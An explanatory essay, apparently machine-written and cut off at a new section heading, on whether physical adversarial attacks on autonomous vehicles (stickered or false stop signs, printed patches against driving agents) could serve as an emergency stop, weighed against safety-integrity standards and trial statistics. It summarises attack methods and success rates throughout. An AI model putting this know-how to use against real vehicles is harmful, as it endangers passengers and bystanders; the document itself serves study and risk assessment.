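# Physical adversarial attacks as a last-resort check on autonomous machines

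## How autonomous machines perceive, and how a changed scene can mislead them

An autonomous machine is a vehicle, drone or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements without a person steering it. Most use neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of examples, to turn camera images and other sensor readings into a description of what is nearby. Since about 2016, security researchers have shown that deliberately changing the surroundings, for example by putting stickers on a road sign, can make that description wrong. They call this a physical adversarial attack. Most of the research treats these attacks as a danger to passengers and passers-by, but they might also let people stop a machine that is out of control. Whether that would work depends partly on how the machine turns images into movements.

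### From the sensors to the brakes

A driverless car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles an hour needs about 15 metres to brake, according to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), so it has to detect the sign from somewhat farther away. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on driverless cars, divides the car's work into perception, planning and control.

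Perception starts with the sensors. A camera produces a flat image that captures colour and lettering but doesn't measure distance directly. A lidar sends out pulses of infrared laser light and uses the reflections to build a point cloud, a set of points in three-dimensional space that traces the shapes around the car. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It is much less detailed, but it measures speed well and keeps working in fog and rain. The lidar's points show the stop sign as a plate on a pole, but the word on it has to come from the camera or a stored map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an account by the driverless-taxi company, describes detailed maps as another input alongside the sensors, which lets the onboard computer focus on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

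The camera picture goes to a detector, a neural network that searches the whole image for objects. It draws a box around each one and attaches a label ("stop sign", "pedestrian") and a confidence score. The detector discards any object that scores below a set threshold.

Detectors sometimes miss real objects or report imaginary ones, so a single image is a poor basis for braking. Another program, the tracker, therefore links detections across successive video frames and keeps a running estimate of where each object is and how it moves. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the two thresholds that govern the tracker. With commonly recommended settings and a camera that takes 30 frames a second, the tracker starts a track only after the detector has found the object in 6 frames, and deletes the track only after 60 consecutive frames without the object.

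Erasing a tracked object takes 60 misses in a row. Sixty frames last two seconds, in which a car at 30 miles an hour covers about 27 metres. That is well over its braking distance, so once the system is tracking a sign, it makes little difference if the detector misses the sign on the final approach. If a detector misses the sign in 98% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of 60 consecutive misses is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30%.

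The planner uses the tracks to predict where everything is heading, then picks a speed and a path, which in this case ends at the stop line. The control stage turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, and Khan and colleagues point out that an early mistake can therefore affect how the vehicle moves.

Real machines increasingly depart from this textbook chain. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, notes a trend towards end-to-end designs, in which a network turns images into driving commands with few or no separate steps between. The design of Waymo's cars is somewhere between the two. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the system fuses camera, lidar and radar readings over time, while a slower model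 that combines vision and language handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A third part uses the output of both to generate possible paths, and a separate onboard layer checks each path before the car follows it. The third part also supplies signals for this check, so an object missing from the car's picture of the scene could plausibly be missing from the check as well.

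### What counts as a physical adversarial attack

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the scene, or to the signals that reach a sensor, meant to make a machine misperceive its surroundings. The attacker does not touch the machine or its software. In the terminology of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, it is an evasion attack, which changes a trained model's input but not the model itself.

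Machines can also fail or stop for reasons other than adversarial attacks. Mud on a lens or a low sun may blind a camera, but nobody arranged either to produce a particular mistake. NIST also distinguishes ordinary inaccuracy from attacks. Radio jamming covers a signal with noise, so the machine loses information rather than receiving wrong information, as it does in an adversarial attack. Hacking means breaking into the software or wiring, for instance to send false commands over a car's internal network. A barrier or net stops a machine by force, whatever the machine perceives. GPS spoofing, in which false satellite signals give a machine the wrong position, is a borderline case. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues class it with older, non-visual attacks, for which the industry has fairly mature countermeasures.

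Researchers classify these attacks by the error they cause. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes hiding attacks from appearing attacks. In a hiding attack, the detector misses a real object, such as a stop sign. In an appearing attack, it reports an object that isn't there, such as a stop sign where there is only a printed sheet. Lidar research usually calls appearing attacks injection, because the attacker adds false points to the point cloud.

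Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack relies on knowledge of the target's inner workings, as when a team trains its own sign-reading network and then designs stickers against it. A black-box attack does without this knowledge, which is the normal situation of someone on a pavement looking at a stranger's car. Black-box attackers usually rely on transfer, which means designing a pattern against a model they can inspect and hoping it also works on another, unseen model. Researchers can test transfer by designing stickers against one detector and showing them to a different one.

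Definitions of success also vary, and a reader who misses this will misread most of the headline numbers. Component-level success means that the attack changed the output of one part, such as making the detector miss a stop sign in seven frames out of ten. System-level success means that the attack changed what the whole machine did, such as making it drive over the stop line. Wang and colleagues argue that component-level success does not imply system-level success, and the tracker's two-second memory is one reason why.

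A proper test of system-level success needs a closed loop, in which the machine's reaction changes what it perceives next. For example, when a car brakes, it approaches the sign more slowly and sees it for longer. If researchers only replay recorded video to a detector, the car in the recording keeps driving the same way whatever the detector reports. Waymo compares such open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but never responds.

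### The stop-sign dispute of 2017 and 2018

Researchers made the first adversarial examples digitally, by altering the pixels of an image file. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a paper on a related attack, credits Kurakin and colleagues with the first physical version in 2016. They printed altered images and photographed them with a phone, and many of the photographs still misled an image classifier. However, the camera hardly moved in these tests, unlike one mounted on a moving car.

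For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a car driving towards it at up to 20 miles an hour. Their network read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from the drive. These results became famous, but the conditions behind them are less well known. The attack was white-box, against classifiers the team had built. A classifier names the object in a picture, while a detector must also find objects in a scene, so the researchers cropped each frame to the sign before the network received it. When they tried a looser, partly random crop on the same network, the average success rate fell to 70%. They stated that detectors were outside the scope of the paper and that black-box use was an open question.

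Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois came to nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017). They altered pictures of stop signs to defeat a detector called YOLO, printed them, and photographed the prints from two distances. With one method, the detector found the altered signs only 45% as often as the clean ones at half a metre, but 96% as often at a metre and a half. The group then attached altered signs, printed smaller than real ones, to a real stop sign one at a time, and drove towards them with a camera on the car's windscreen. In one case the detector labelled the sign a sports ball for two frames and got the remaining frames right. The group reasoned that a pattern that works only from certain distances and angles cannot do much harm to a moving car, because a majority vote over frames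 would identify the sign correctly.

This evidence also had weaknesses. At 1.5 metres the detector found even the clean prints only 28% of the time, so the reassuring 96% comes from comparing two low detection rates. Lu and colleagues conceded that much of the effort in their attack on the detector went to irrelevant outputs, and that the attack may have produced weak examples.

Their next paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, October 2017), was harder to answer. They ran the other team's own images and videos through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both found the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They explained the result by the way images are cropped. A tight crop, resized to a standard format, removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle, so a classifier receives much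 the same picture each time. A detector has to place its own box, which never fits exactly, so the pattern's position and scale vary from frame to frame. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

That held for about two months, until three of the same sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, fooled a detector with printed signs themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), though only by making large and obvious changes to the sign. Of three altered signs that worked reliably in digital video, two fooled the detector only occasionally once printed. The third, with a far more extreme pattern, escaped detection in a drive-by video, though the researchers acknowledged that poor contrast with a tree behind it may have helped.

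The other team replied in the same month with *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), which reported a stickered sign that YOLO detected only from three or four feet away, too late for a car to react. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gave the full figures. With stickers on the sign, YOLO missed it in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign raised the outdoor figure to 72.5%. The team also tested the poster on Faster R-CNN, a detector they had not used to design it. Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

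The sceptics were wrong to doubt that a physical object could fool a detector, but their reasons for doubt have held up better. Attacks succeeded less often outdoors, and much less often against an unfamiliar detector. The 2018 tests also covered distances of only up to 30 feet (about nine metres), which is shorter than the braking distance of a car at 30 miles an hour. A tracker might have registered the sign long before the car came that close. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles and real driverless cars to future work, and later tests on complete vehicles addressed the gap.

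Both groups feared a car that would fail to stop. An appearing attack could instead make a car brake on an empty road. A bystander or the police might want that if a machine is endangering people and its operator cannot or will not halt it. They would need no password and no help from the maker. But an emergency control has to bring a machine to a safe state on demand when normal control has failed, and a pattern that misleads an unfamiliar detector in 40% of outdoor frames is far too unreliable for that. Could a weakness of this kind ever give people dependable control over a machine that must stop?

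## What an emergency control must be able to do

Safety engineers measure a protective system's dependability by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when someone needs it. A fire sprinkler may sit idle for thirty years, so its breakdowns per hour matter less than whether it releases water during a fire. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies this measure to systems that have to act no more than about once a year. Almost anyone who carried an emergency control for runaway cars or drones would need it no more often than that.

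### How often a safety system may fail

The main international standard for electrical and computerised safety systems is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, usually shortened to SIL. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide from an industry group that helps companies apply the standard, gives these ranges:

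| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | from 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | from 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | from 1 in 100,000 to just under 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The last column is the inverse of the middle one. If a system fails once in 100 demands, one accident happens where 100 would have happened without it.

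A control that works exactly nine times in ten just misses the lowest level, and there is nothing below that. The draft third edition of the standard's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), leaves out of its scope any system that is the only protection needed and that can do its job at less than SIL 1. (Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and the 2010 edition is still the published one.)

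These figures are strict but not unusual. An older report by STUK, Finland's nuclear safety authority, quotes a rule that a reactor's emergency shutdown must fail less than once in 100,000 demands. People fail much more often. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action about one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best. Regulators are also wary of complicated software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, does not let the owner of such a system claim fewer than about three failures in ten demands without a robust case. A physical adversarial attack would depend on both a person under stress and a neural network that the person has never examined.

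A safety integrity level covers more than a measured failure rate. Hardware mostly fails at random, as when a valve sticks, but software fails systematically, meaning the same inputs trigger the same fault every time. According to the IEC draft, nobody can, in general, put a probability on systematic failures. The standard therefore adds requirements for how engineers specify, design, check and maintain the system. An attack on someone else's machine could hardly meet those requirements, because the people relying on the attack don't control the machine's software.

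### Independence from the machine

HSE defines independence as the ability of a system to act alone, without relying on or being influenced by other protective measures, control systems or shared utilities. If a car's emergency brake runs on the same computer as its ordinary driving, a computer crash disables both. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024) therefore tells inspectors to give no credit to a safety system unless its owner can show that it is independent of the fault it guards against.

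Physical attacks do well on part of this test, since they would still work during a network failure or when a company doesn't answer the phone.

Physical adversarial attacks work only through the target's own cameras, detector, tracker, planner and brakes. HSE counts every element that a safety function needs as part of the safety system, so by that rule the emergency control includes somebody else's car as well as the printed sheet. If the car is dangerous because its detector has stopped reporting pedestrians, a false stop sign would have to pass through that same detector. The sheet would also not stop a car whose brakes have failed.

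That leaves machines that perceive correctly and respond normally but are doing the wrong thing, such as a delivery robot that a thief has sent into a crowd or a car whose owner refuses to call it back. ONR does let an owner claim credit for a system that isn't fully independent, if the owner can show that the shared parts won't stop it from working. To show this for an attack, a bystander would have to know what had gone wrong inside the machine, and usually doesn't.

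### The argument for relying on attacks

Anyone who says that people could rely on physical adversarial attacks as an emergency control needs all of the following to be true:

1. The attack changes what the machine does, and not only what its detector reports.
2. It works on machines that nobody has studied beforehand.
3. The changed behaviour brings the machine to a safe state.
4. It stops the right machine and leaves others alone.
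5. It still works after the makers learn of it.

Under the first premise, fooling a single component is not enough, because the tracker's memory can cancel the effect before it changes how the car drives. HSE also counts timeliness as part of performance. If a car needs 15 metres to brake, an attack that takes effect with 10 metres left has failed, even if the car eventually stops.

An emergency control needs to work on unfamiliar machines because people don't choose which machine endangers them. Researchers can buy one car and study it for months, but a pedestrian has to deal with whatever vehicle approaches. Police in a city with only two driverless fleets could use a control that works only on those fleets, but to study them they would still need access to the cars or a great many tests.

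Changing the machine's behaviour isn't enough if the new behaviour is also dangerous. A car that swerves onto the pavement has certainly reacted. ONR expects evidence that a plant will remain safe after its safety system has acted, either indefinitely or for long enough to bring in something else. It also expects that the system will not reset itself once the reading that triggered it returns to normal. A misled machine might do exactly that, and drive on as soon as the false sign is out of view. (What counts as a safe state differs between a car, a drone and a robot arm.)

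Selectivity, meaning that the attack stops one machine without affecting its neighbours, matters for safety as well as fairness. A sign held up beside a car is visible to every other car on the street. ONR warns that safety systems can create new hazards when they operate at the wrong time or in unexpected ways, and hard braking in fast traffic is an obvious case. ONR also expects a safety system to have some means of preventing unauthorised access. An attack that needs no password has none, which makes it attractive to a bystander but equally available to a robber who wants to stop a delivery van.

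The last premise is that the control must keep working over time. Carmakers have good reason to treat the weakness an attack exploits as a defect and remove it. They might also remove it by accident. ONR limits claims on shared systems partly because later changes to one function can inadvertently affect another. Safety engineers deal with hidden deterioration through proof tests, which are regular trials that reveal unnoticed faults, and HSE calls the frequency of these tests critical to the chance of failure. But regular trials on real cars would be hard to hide from their makers, so checking that the attack still works would help them fix the weakness.

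Weaknesses in several premises also compound. Suppose an attack works on 90% of models, changes a susceptible machine's behaviour 90% of the time, and produces a safe state in 90% of those cases. The overall success rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For an overall rate of 90%, each of the three figures would have to be about 97%.

These requirements apply to *relying* on a control, which means planning around it and giving up other protection because of it. The standard is much lower for someone whose only alternative is to do nothing. An attack that works three times in ten is worth trying if it is unlikely to make things worse, even if the makers will have fixed the weakness by next month or the attack wouldn't work on other models. The requirements for a safe state and for selectivity relax far less, because an attempt that sends a car into a bus queue is worse than no attempt.

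### What a few successful trials can show

Testing attacks on complete machines is expensive, so there are often few trials, and a short run of successes may not show that an attack is reliable.

Suppose a control has a fixed probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians ask how large *p* could be before such a perfect record became a fluke, and by convention they often draw the line at a chance of 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

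*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, derives the same formula for side effects that no patient in the trial has suffered.

With three trials and no failures, the bound is 63%. A control that fails almost two times in three would still pass three tests in a row about once in twenty tries. Ten trials without a failure lower the bound to 26%, which isn't close to SIL 1. It takes 29 to get below 10% and 299 to get below 1%. If one trial fails, it takes 46 trials rather than 29 to show a failure rate under 10%. A control that works in nine trials out of ten could still have a true failure rate of about 39%.

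Medical researchers often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at 3/*n*. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the rule holds for samples larger than 30. For three trials it gives a bound of 100%, which is useless.

The bound is the highest failure rate that the trials can't rule out, but after three successes in three trials the true rate might well be close to zero. Stricter claims need far more tests. ONR, which asks for 99% confidence rather than 95%, says that supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 tests without a failure.

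The calculation also depends on two assumptions that attack experiments easily break. One is that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the next. The video frames that Eykholt and colleagues counted were not independent, because neighbouring frames show the same sign in nearly the same light from nearly the same place. A thousand frames from one drive may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

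The other assumption is that the trials are representative. ONR wants test cases picked at random, in proportion to how often each situation would arise in real use, and run on a system set up exactly as it will be in service. Ten runs at midday past one sign on an empty test track are weak evidence of how the attack would work on a wet evening in traffic, or on other cars. If all ten trials use one model of car, they count as only one trial of whether the attack works on models in general, and with *n* = 1 the upper bound is 95%.

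Small experiments can still be good security research, because one or two successful attacks are enough to show that a car has a dangerous weakness. If strangers could exploit that weakness, even a one-in-ten success rate would be alarming. An emergency control must be shown to work reliably, so the same success rate would make it close to worthless. An impressive result in a security paper can therefore be weak evidence that an attack is dependable enough for emergency use.

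### The same control in two pairs of hands

Imagine a device that stops nine in ten driverless machines, and suppose for the moment that everyone knows the figure is right.

A pedestrian is carrying an emergency control when a driverless van starts pushing a man slowly against a wall. Nobody answers the operator's emergency number, and the van is too heavy to move. Using the control raises the chance of stopping the van from roughly zero to 90%. If panic makes the pedestrian use it incorrectly one time in ten, which is HSE's failure rate for plant operators, the chance is still about 81%. If a failed attempt doesn't change what the van does, the pedestrian should try, even if the chance of success is only 50%.

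If the police force of a large city used the device 200 times a year, about 20 machines wouldn't stop. That is still far better than having no device, and the number of dangerous incidents would have to grow tenfold before as many machines failed to stop as without it. The police would have good reason to carry the device if they also kept their barriers and didn't send officers to stand in front of moving vehicles.

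But this wrongly assumes that software failures are scattered at random. The device might work on every machine except one company's cars, which make up a tenth of the city's fleet, and its average would still be nine in ten. If a faulty update then sends that company's cars through red lights all over the city, the device fails every time. A second attempt would fail too, as would a second officer with an identical device. If failures were independent, two attempts would both fail only once in a hundred cases. But ONR points out that simple duplication brings limited benefit when the cause is a software fault, since both copies may meet the same inputs.

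The police could instead carry several different attacks, in case a car is immune to one of them. That is a more serious idea, but the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is suspicious of the equivalent in nuclear plants, where owners add up small reliability claims for several weak computer-based systems that might share a hidden flaw. ONR advises inspectors to accept a combined claim no better than about one failure in every ten times the systems are needed.

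The police would need to know in advance which machines the device can't stop, and they can't learn this from an average success rate. They would have to test each model separately and retest it after every software change. For ten models, each updated four times a year, showing a failure rate under 10% for every version would take at least 1,160 trials a year, all of them successful.

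## Cameras: from a misread sign to a changed drive

A bystander can carry a printed sheet more easily than a laser, so cameras are the natural target for an emergency control that anybody could use. Stop signs are the most studied target. Researchers have tried stop-sign attacks on simulated cars that track, plan and brake, and on production cars from several makers. These tests provide enough evidence to judge two of the five premises: that an attack changes what the machine does, and that it works on machines nobody has studied beforehand.

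### Simulated cars that stopped anyway

Wang and colleagues tested the first of these premises in 2023. They printed full-size stop signs carrying the strongest published hiding attacks, put them beside a road, and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They used the videos to measure how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. They then ran a simulated car in a closed loop, with a tracker, a planner and brakes, and deleted its stop-sign detections at random, at the rates they had measured. They tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, running each pairing ten times at each speed.

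The most effective attack made the car's detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time, but the car never crossed the stop line in 150 runs.

Much of that 71.2% reflects the detector's short range rather than the attack. The figure averages results over nine distance bands, and the detector, an old version of YOLO, found almost no signs beyond 20 metres, whether altered or clean. All five bands beyond that distance were counted as successes. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The pattern made detection worse only in the last ten metres, by which point even a car travelling at 25 miles an hour has to be braking.

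Another attack did work at longer range against a newer version of YOLO, cutting the detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2% between 20 and 25 metres. But between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 miles an hour has to brake, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, and the tracker registered it in time.

Each pairing had thirty runs, and zero violations in thirty runs is still consistent with a true violation rate of nearly 10%. The simulator also drew each miss independently, while real misses tend to cluster, which makes the long gaps in detection that a hiding attack needs more likely. The result also does not extend to everything a car has to detect. When the hidden object was a pedestrian in a printed T-shirt, an existing attack led to a collision in about 47% of simulated runs.

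Wang and colleagues then redesigned the stop-sign attacks to account for the whole car, focusing on the distances at which a missed sign could still affect braking. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average, though the increase varied widely. One redesigned sign caused violations in all ten runs at 35 miles an hour, eight at 30, and none at 25. After further changes, it caused a violation in one of ten runs at 25.

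A faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. A car that brakes gently also has to start farther away. At 35 miles an hour with gentle braking, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and in 50% with another. With hard braking it caused none. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the redesigned attack in a different simulator at 20 to 40 kilometres an hour. The unprotected car again did worse as its speed rose, while a car with their defence software stopped safely.

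Fooling a detector can change how a vehicle drives, at least in a simulator and when the attacker knows the detector's inner workings. This supports the first premise. But the outcome depended on speed, braking and tracker settings, all of which a bystander would have to guess.

### Four production cars on a car-park roof

Carmakers don't publish their detectors, so an attack on a production car has to rely on transfer. Two earlier papers had each tried this on a single car model, once per attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a much larger test, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. (Ningfei Wang led both this study and the simulation study.)

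The team borrowed or rented four recent models from best-selling brands in the American market and drove them at 5 miles an hour past altered signs on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, including one that could do both. The team tested each of these five functions against six attacks, designed by using each of three published methods against each of two public detectors. They tried each of the 30 combinations three times.

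Two of the thirty combinations worked in all three trials, and the other twenty-eight had no effect. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks, which had mostly measured how well attacks transferred between public models. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and nothing affected its speed-limit recognition.

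The published transfer rates did not predict which attack would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two perfect scores.

Three runs are too few to prove that an attack always works or that it never does. Wang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a few more would probably have changed nothing, because every approach to a sign gave the car's software many chances to detect it and the result still never varied. They also had a practical reason not to do more, since testing one car already took more than two hours and the sunlight would have changed during a much longer session. Together, the 84 failed runs still make it very unlikely that these attacks often work on cars of this kind.

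The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

A more serious limitation is that the test counted an attack as successful if the sign was merely missing from the dashboard display, and a person was driving. The test is far more realistic than running a public detector on video of a sign, but it doesn't show what any of these cars would have done by itself.

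The attacks either worked every time on a given car or never worked, so the pattern of results matters more than the average for someone who wants an emergency control. A person carrying one of the two successful signs could affect one model out of four, and trying again on the other three would not help.

### Why a false sign may need only one sighting

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars remembered signs for longer than an ordinary tracker would. They parked each car, showed it a normal traffic sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory the whole time. A speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the empty spot, and a stop sign stayed on the display until the car had gone by.

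Sign memory has opposite effects on the two kinds of attack. Suppose that a car has *m* separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and that an attack succeeds at each moment with probability *f*. If the moments are independent, then

chance of hiding a real sign = *f*^*m*,

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

Because one detection puts a sign into memory, a hiding attack has to succeed every time, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If each attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each of ten moments, hiding works about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10) and appearing about 99.9%. Both attacks would score 50% on the usual measure, the share of frames in which the detector is wrong.

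A hiding attack must work about 99% of the time at each moment to have a 90% chance of succeeding over ten moments, while an appearing attack needs to work only about 21% of the time at each moment.

A "stop" signal is a more promising use of these weaknesses than the attacks that made them famous, because making a car run a stop sign means suppressing every sighting of it, while making the car stop may take only one false sighting. Ordinary trackers have a similar bias, since they start a track much more readily than they delete one. Designers presumably prefer this because a car that ignores a real stop sign is usually more dangerous than one that stops for an imaginary sign.

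The 99.9% is still too high, because it assumes that the ten moments are independent. If a detector is either susceptible to a pattern or immune to it, all ten moments have the same outcome, and both attacks succeed 50% of the time. The results from the car-park roof, where no combination gave a mixed score, look more like this second case. An appearing attack in the example would then have a real chance of success between 50% and 99.9%, possibly near the lower end.

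The formula also counts a false sign as a success when the car first detects it too late to brake, such as from two metres away. If only the first four of the ten moments leave enough room to brake, the figure falls from 99.9% to about 94%, still assuming the moments are independent.

Sign memory can't fully explain why the hiding attacks failed. Only two of the cars recognised stop signs. The attacks worked on the one with sign memory, but all six failed on the one without it.

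The same arithmetic applied in an older study of drones. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested whether printed patches could hide a military vehicle from aerial cameras. They put patches on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet, with full knowledge of the three detectors they were trying to fool. In digital tests the patches cut detection almost to zero, but the printed versions stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. At the distances from which military aircraft usually watch, a patch might have to be the size of a football field.

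Zhang and colleagues added that even a patch that worked in 99% of frames would let the detector identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough to track it. They concluded that hiding attacks pose less risk to American military systems than the academic literature implies, and that ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly says that conventional hacking is often more practical for someone who already has access to a system. But RAND's study left deception, meaning decoys that create false detections, to future work, so its conclusion about hiding attacks doesn't carry over to a false "stop".

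### False signs on real cars

The commercial test at NDSS covered only hiding attacks. For appearing attacks, Wang and colleagues calculated the results instead. Zhao and colleagues had designed both kinds of attack, and Wang's team printed patterns by Zhao's method, filmed them outdoors, and put the measured rates into formulas like those above. Against six detectors that the patterns were not designed for, the calculated rate was 12.4% for the hiding attack and 64.2% for the appearing attack. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the rates were 45.1% and 87.6%. The appearing attack did much better, as the theory predicts, but its best rate is just short of the 90% that the lowest safety integrity level requires.

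Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested appearing attacks on real cars. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art to people but that detectors classify as traffic signs. The pictures worked 83.3% of the time on average across a range of distances, angles and lighting, and 97% of the time on two production cars from leading brands, whose software the team could not inspect.

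This is the best evidence so far that a printed appearing attack can transfer to cars on sale. The success rate is far above the 6.67% for hiding, and the arithmetic suggests a difference in that direction. But the team again judged success by the dashboard, not by whether the car braked, and none of the false signs in the production-car tests was a stop sign. The sample is also tiny. Both models tested were susceptible, but by the usual 95% bound, up to 78% of models could still be immune.

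Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation, where their pictures triggered a needless emergency stop every time and older attacks never did. Those older attacks included the one by Zhao and colleagues, for which the formula had predicted 64.2% on unfamiliar detectors. Either the simulated car needed more than one good sighting before it braked, or the older pattern never produced one. In both cases, the formula was a poor predictor of what a whole car would do, and it overestimated the attack's chance of stopping one.

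### Attacks on complete driving agents

An end-to-end design may have no separate list of detected signs to which an attack could add a false one. Researchers who study such designs therefore try to change the driving command itself. They test a complete driving agent, which is all the software that turns camera images and other inputs into steering, throttle and brake commands.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, an annual research competition in which teams submit software to drive a simulated car through a town. They left the agents' code unchanged and added printed patches to the scene, some meant to stop the car and others to steer it out of its lane.

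The stopping patches worked on all three agents, bringing each car to a halt before it finished its route. The team repeated the test three times with the agent TCP and got the same result each time. A patch of random noise had no effect, and neither did a patch that the team had not adjusted for the simulator's lighting.

At first, every patch meant to change the steering failed, although the patches did change the direction that the neural network chose. In TCP and a second agent, NEAT, a simple rule applied after the network steered towards the next point on the GPS route if the chosen direction strayed too far from it. When Wong and colleagues replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, the cars still stayed in lane. With the rule switched off, a patch could push TCP out of its lane, but NEAT kept making the correct turn, probably because of the routine that converts a planned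 path into steering.

The difference between stopping and steering probably comes from what other information the agent has. Software can check a turn against the GPS route, which is an independent record of which way the car should go, but the route doesn't show whether a child has just stepped into the road. These agents had no other source that could distinguish a false reason to stop from a real one, and it is reasonable for a designer to let the car brake when the evidence is unclear.

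That is encouraging for the first premise, but much less so for the second. The researchers had access to the networks' internal parameters, and before designing each patch they drove the target agent through the chosen street several times to record what its camera saw. People who need to stop a runaway car can't do these test drives first. The researchers also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which removed one of the main difficulties of working outdoors. The three agents date from 2021 and 2022 and used no lidar, while newer entries in the competition increasingly combine lidar with cameras.

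Later results on complete agents are mixed. *AD²* (2026) reports that end-to-end agents drove significantly worse in closed-loop simulation when an attack disturbed only some of their camera frames. This would be expected of a design without a long-lasting tracker, although the attack interfered with the camera's signal rather than using a printed pattern. *Off the Rails* (2026) compared digital attacks with simulated patches on several newer end-to-end planners. One planner did badly under the digital attacks, but patches lowered its performance by at most 3.3%. The paper attributes this to the small part of the image a patch can change, not to any general robustness in the planner. A bystander could use only a patch, so the cause hardly matters in that case.

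Steering attacks have since improved. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports high success rates in diverting two complete agents, one of them TCP, over a long drive. Its attack adjusted continuously to the car's position, whereas Wong and colleagues used fixed patches. So the GPS rules that defeated a fixed patch do not give complete protection. But it is hard to imagine a frightened pedestrian making a car safe with an attack that needs constant adjustment during the drive.

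Tests on small real vehicles agree with the simulations. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines onto a track in front of two kinds of low-cost research vehicle, and the vehicles steered well away from their normal path. The tests were a physical closed loop, since each vehicle's camera saw the track from a new position as the vehicle moved. But the vehicles travelled at only one to two metres a second under controlled lighting, with a single camera and a network that chose the steering directly. They also lacked the kind of GPS rule that protected TCP. A misread scene seems to affect movement more directly in simpler machines like these. The study's other attacks assumed that someone had already broken into the software, so they aren't evidence of what a bystander could do.

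### Cars with several cameras, and cars nobody has studied

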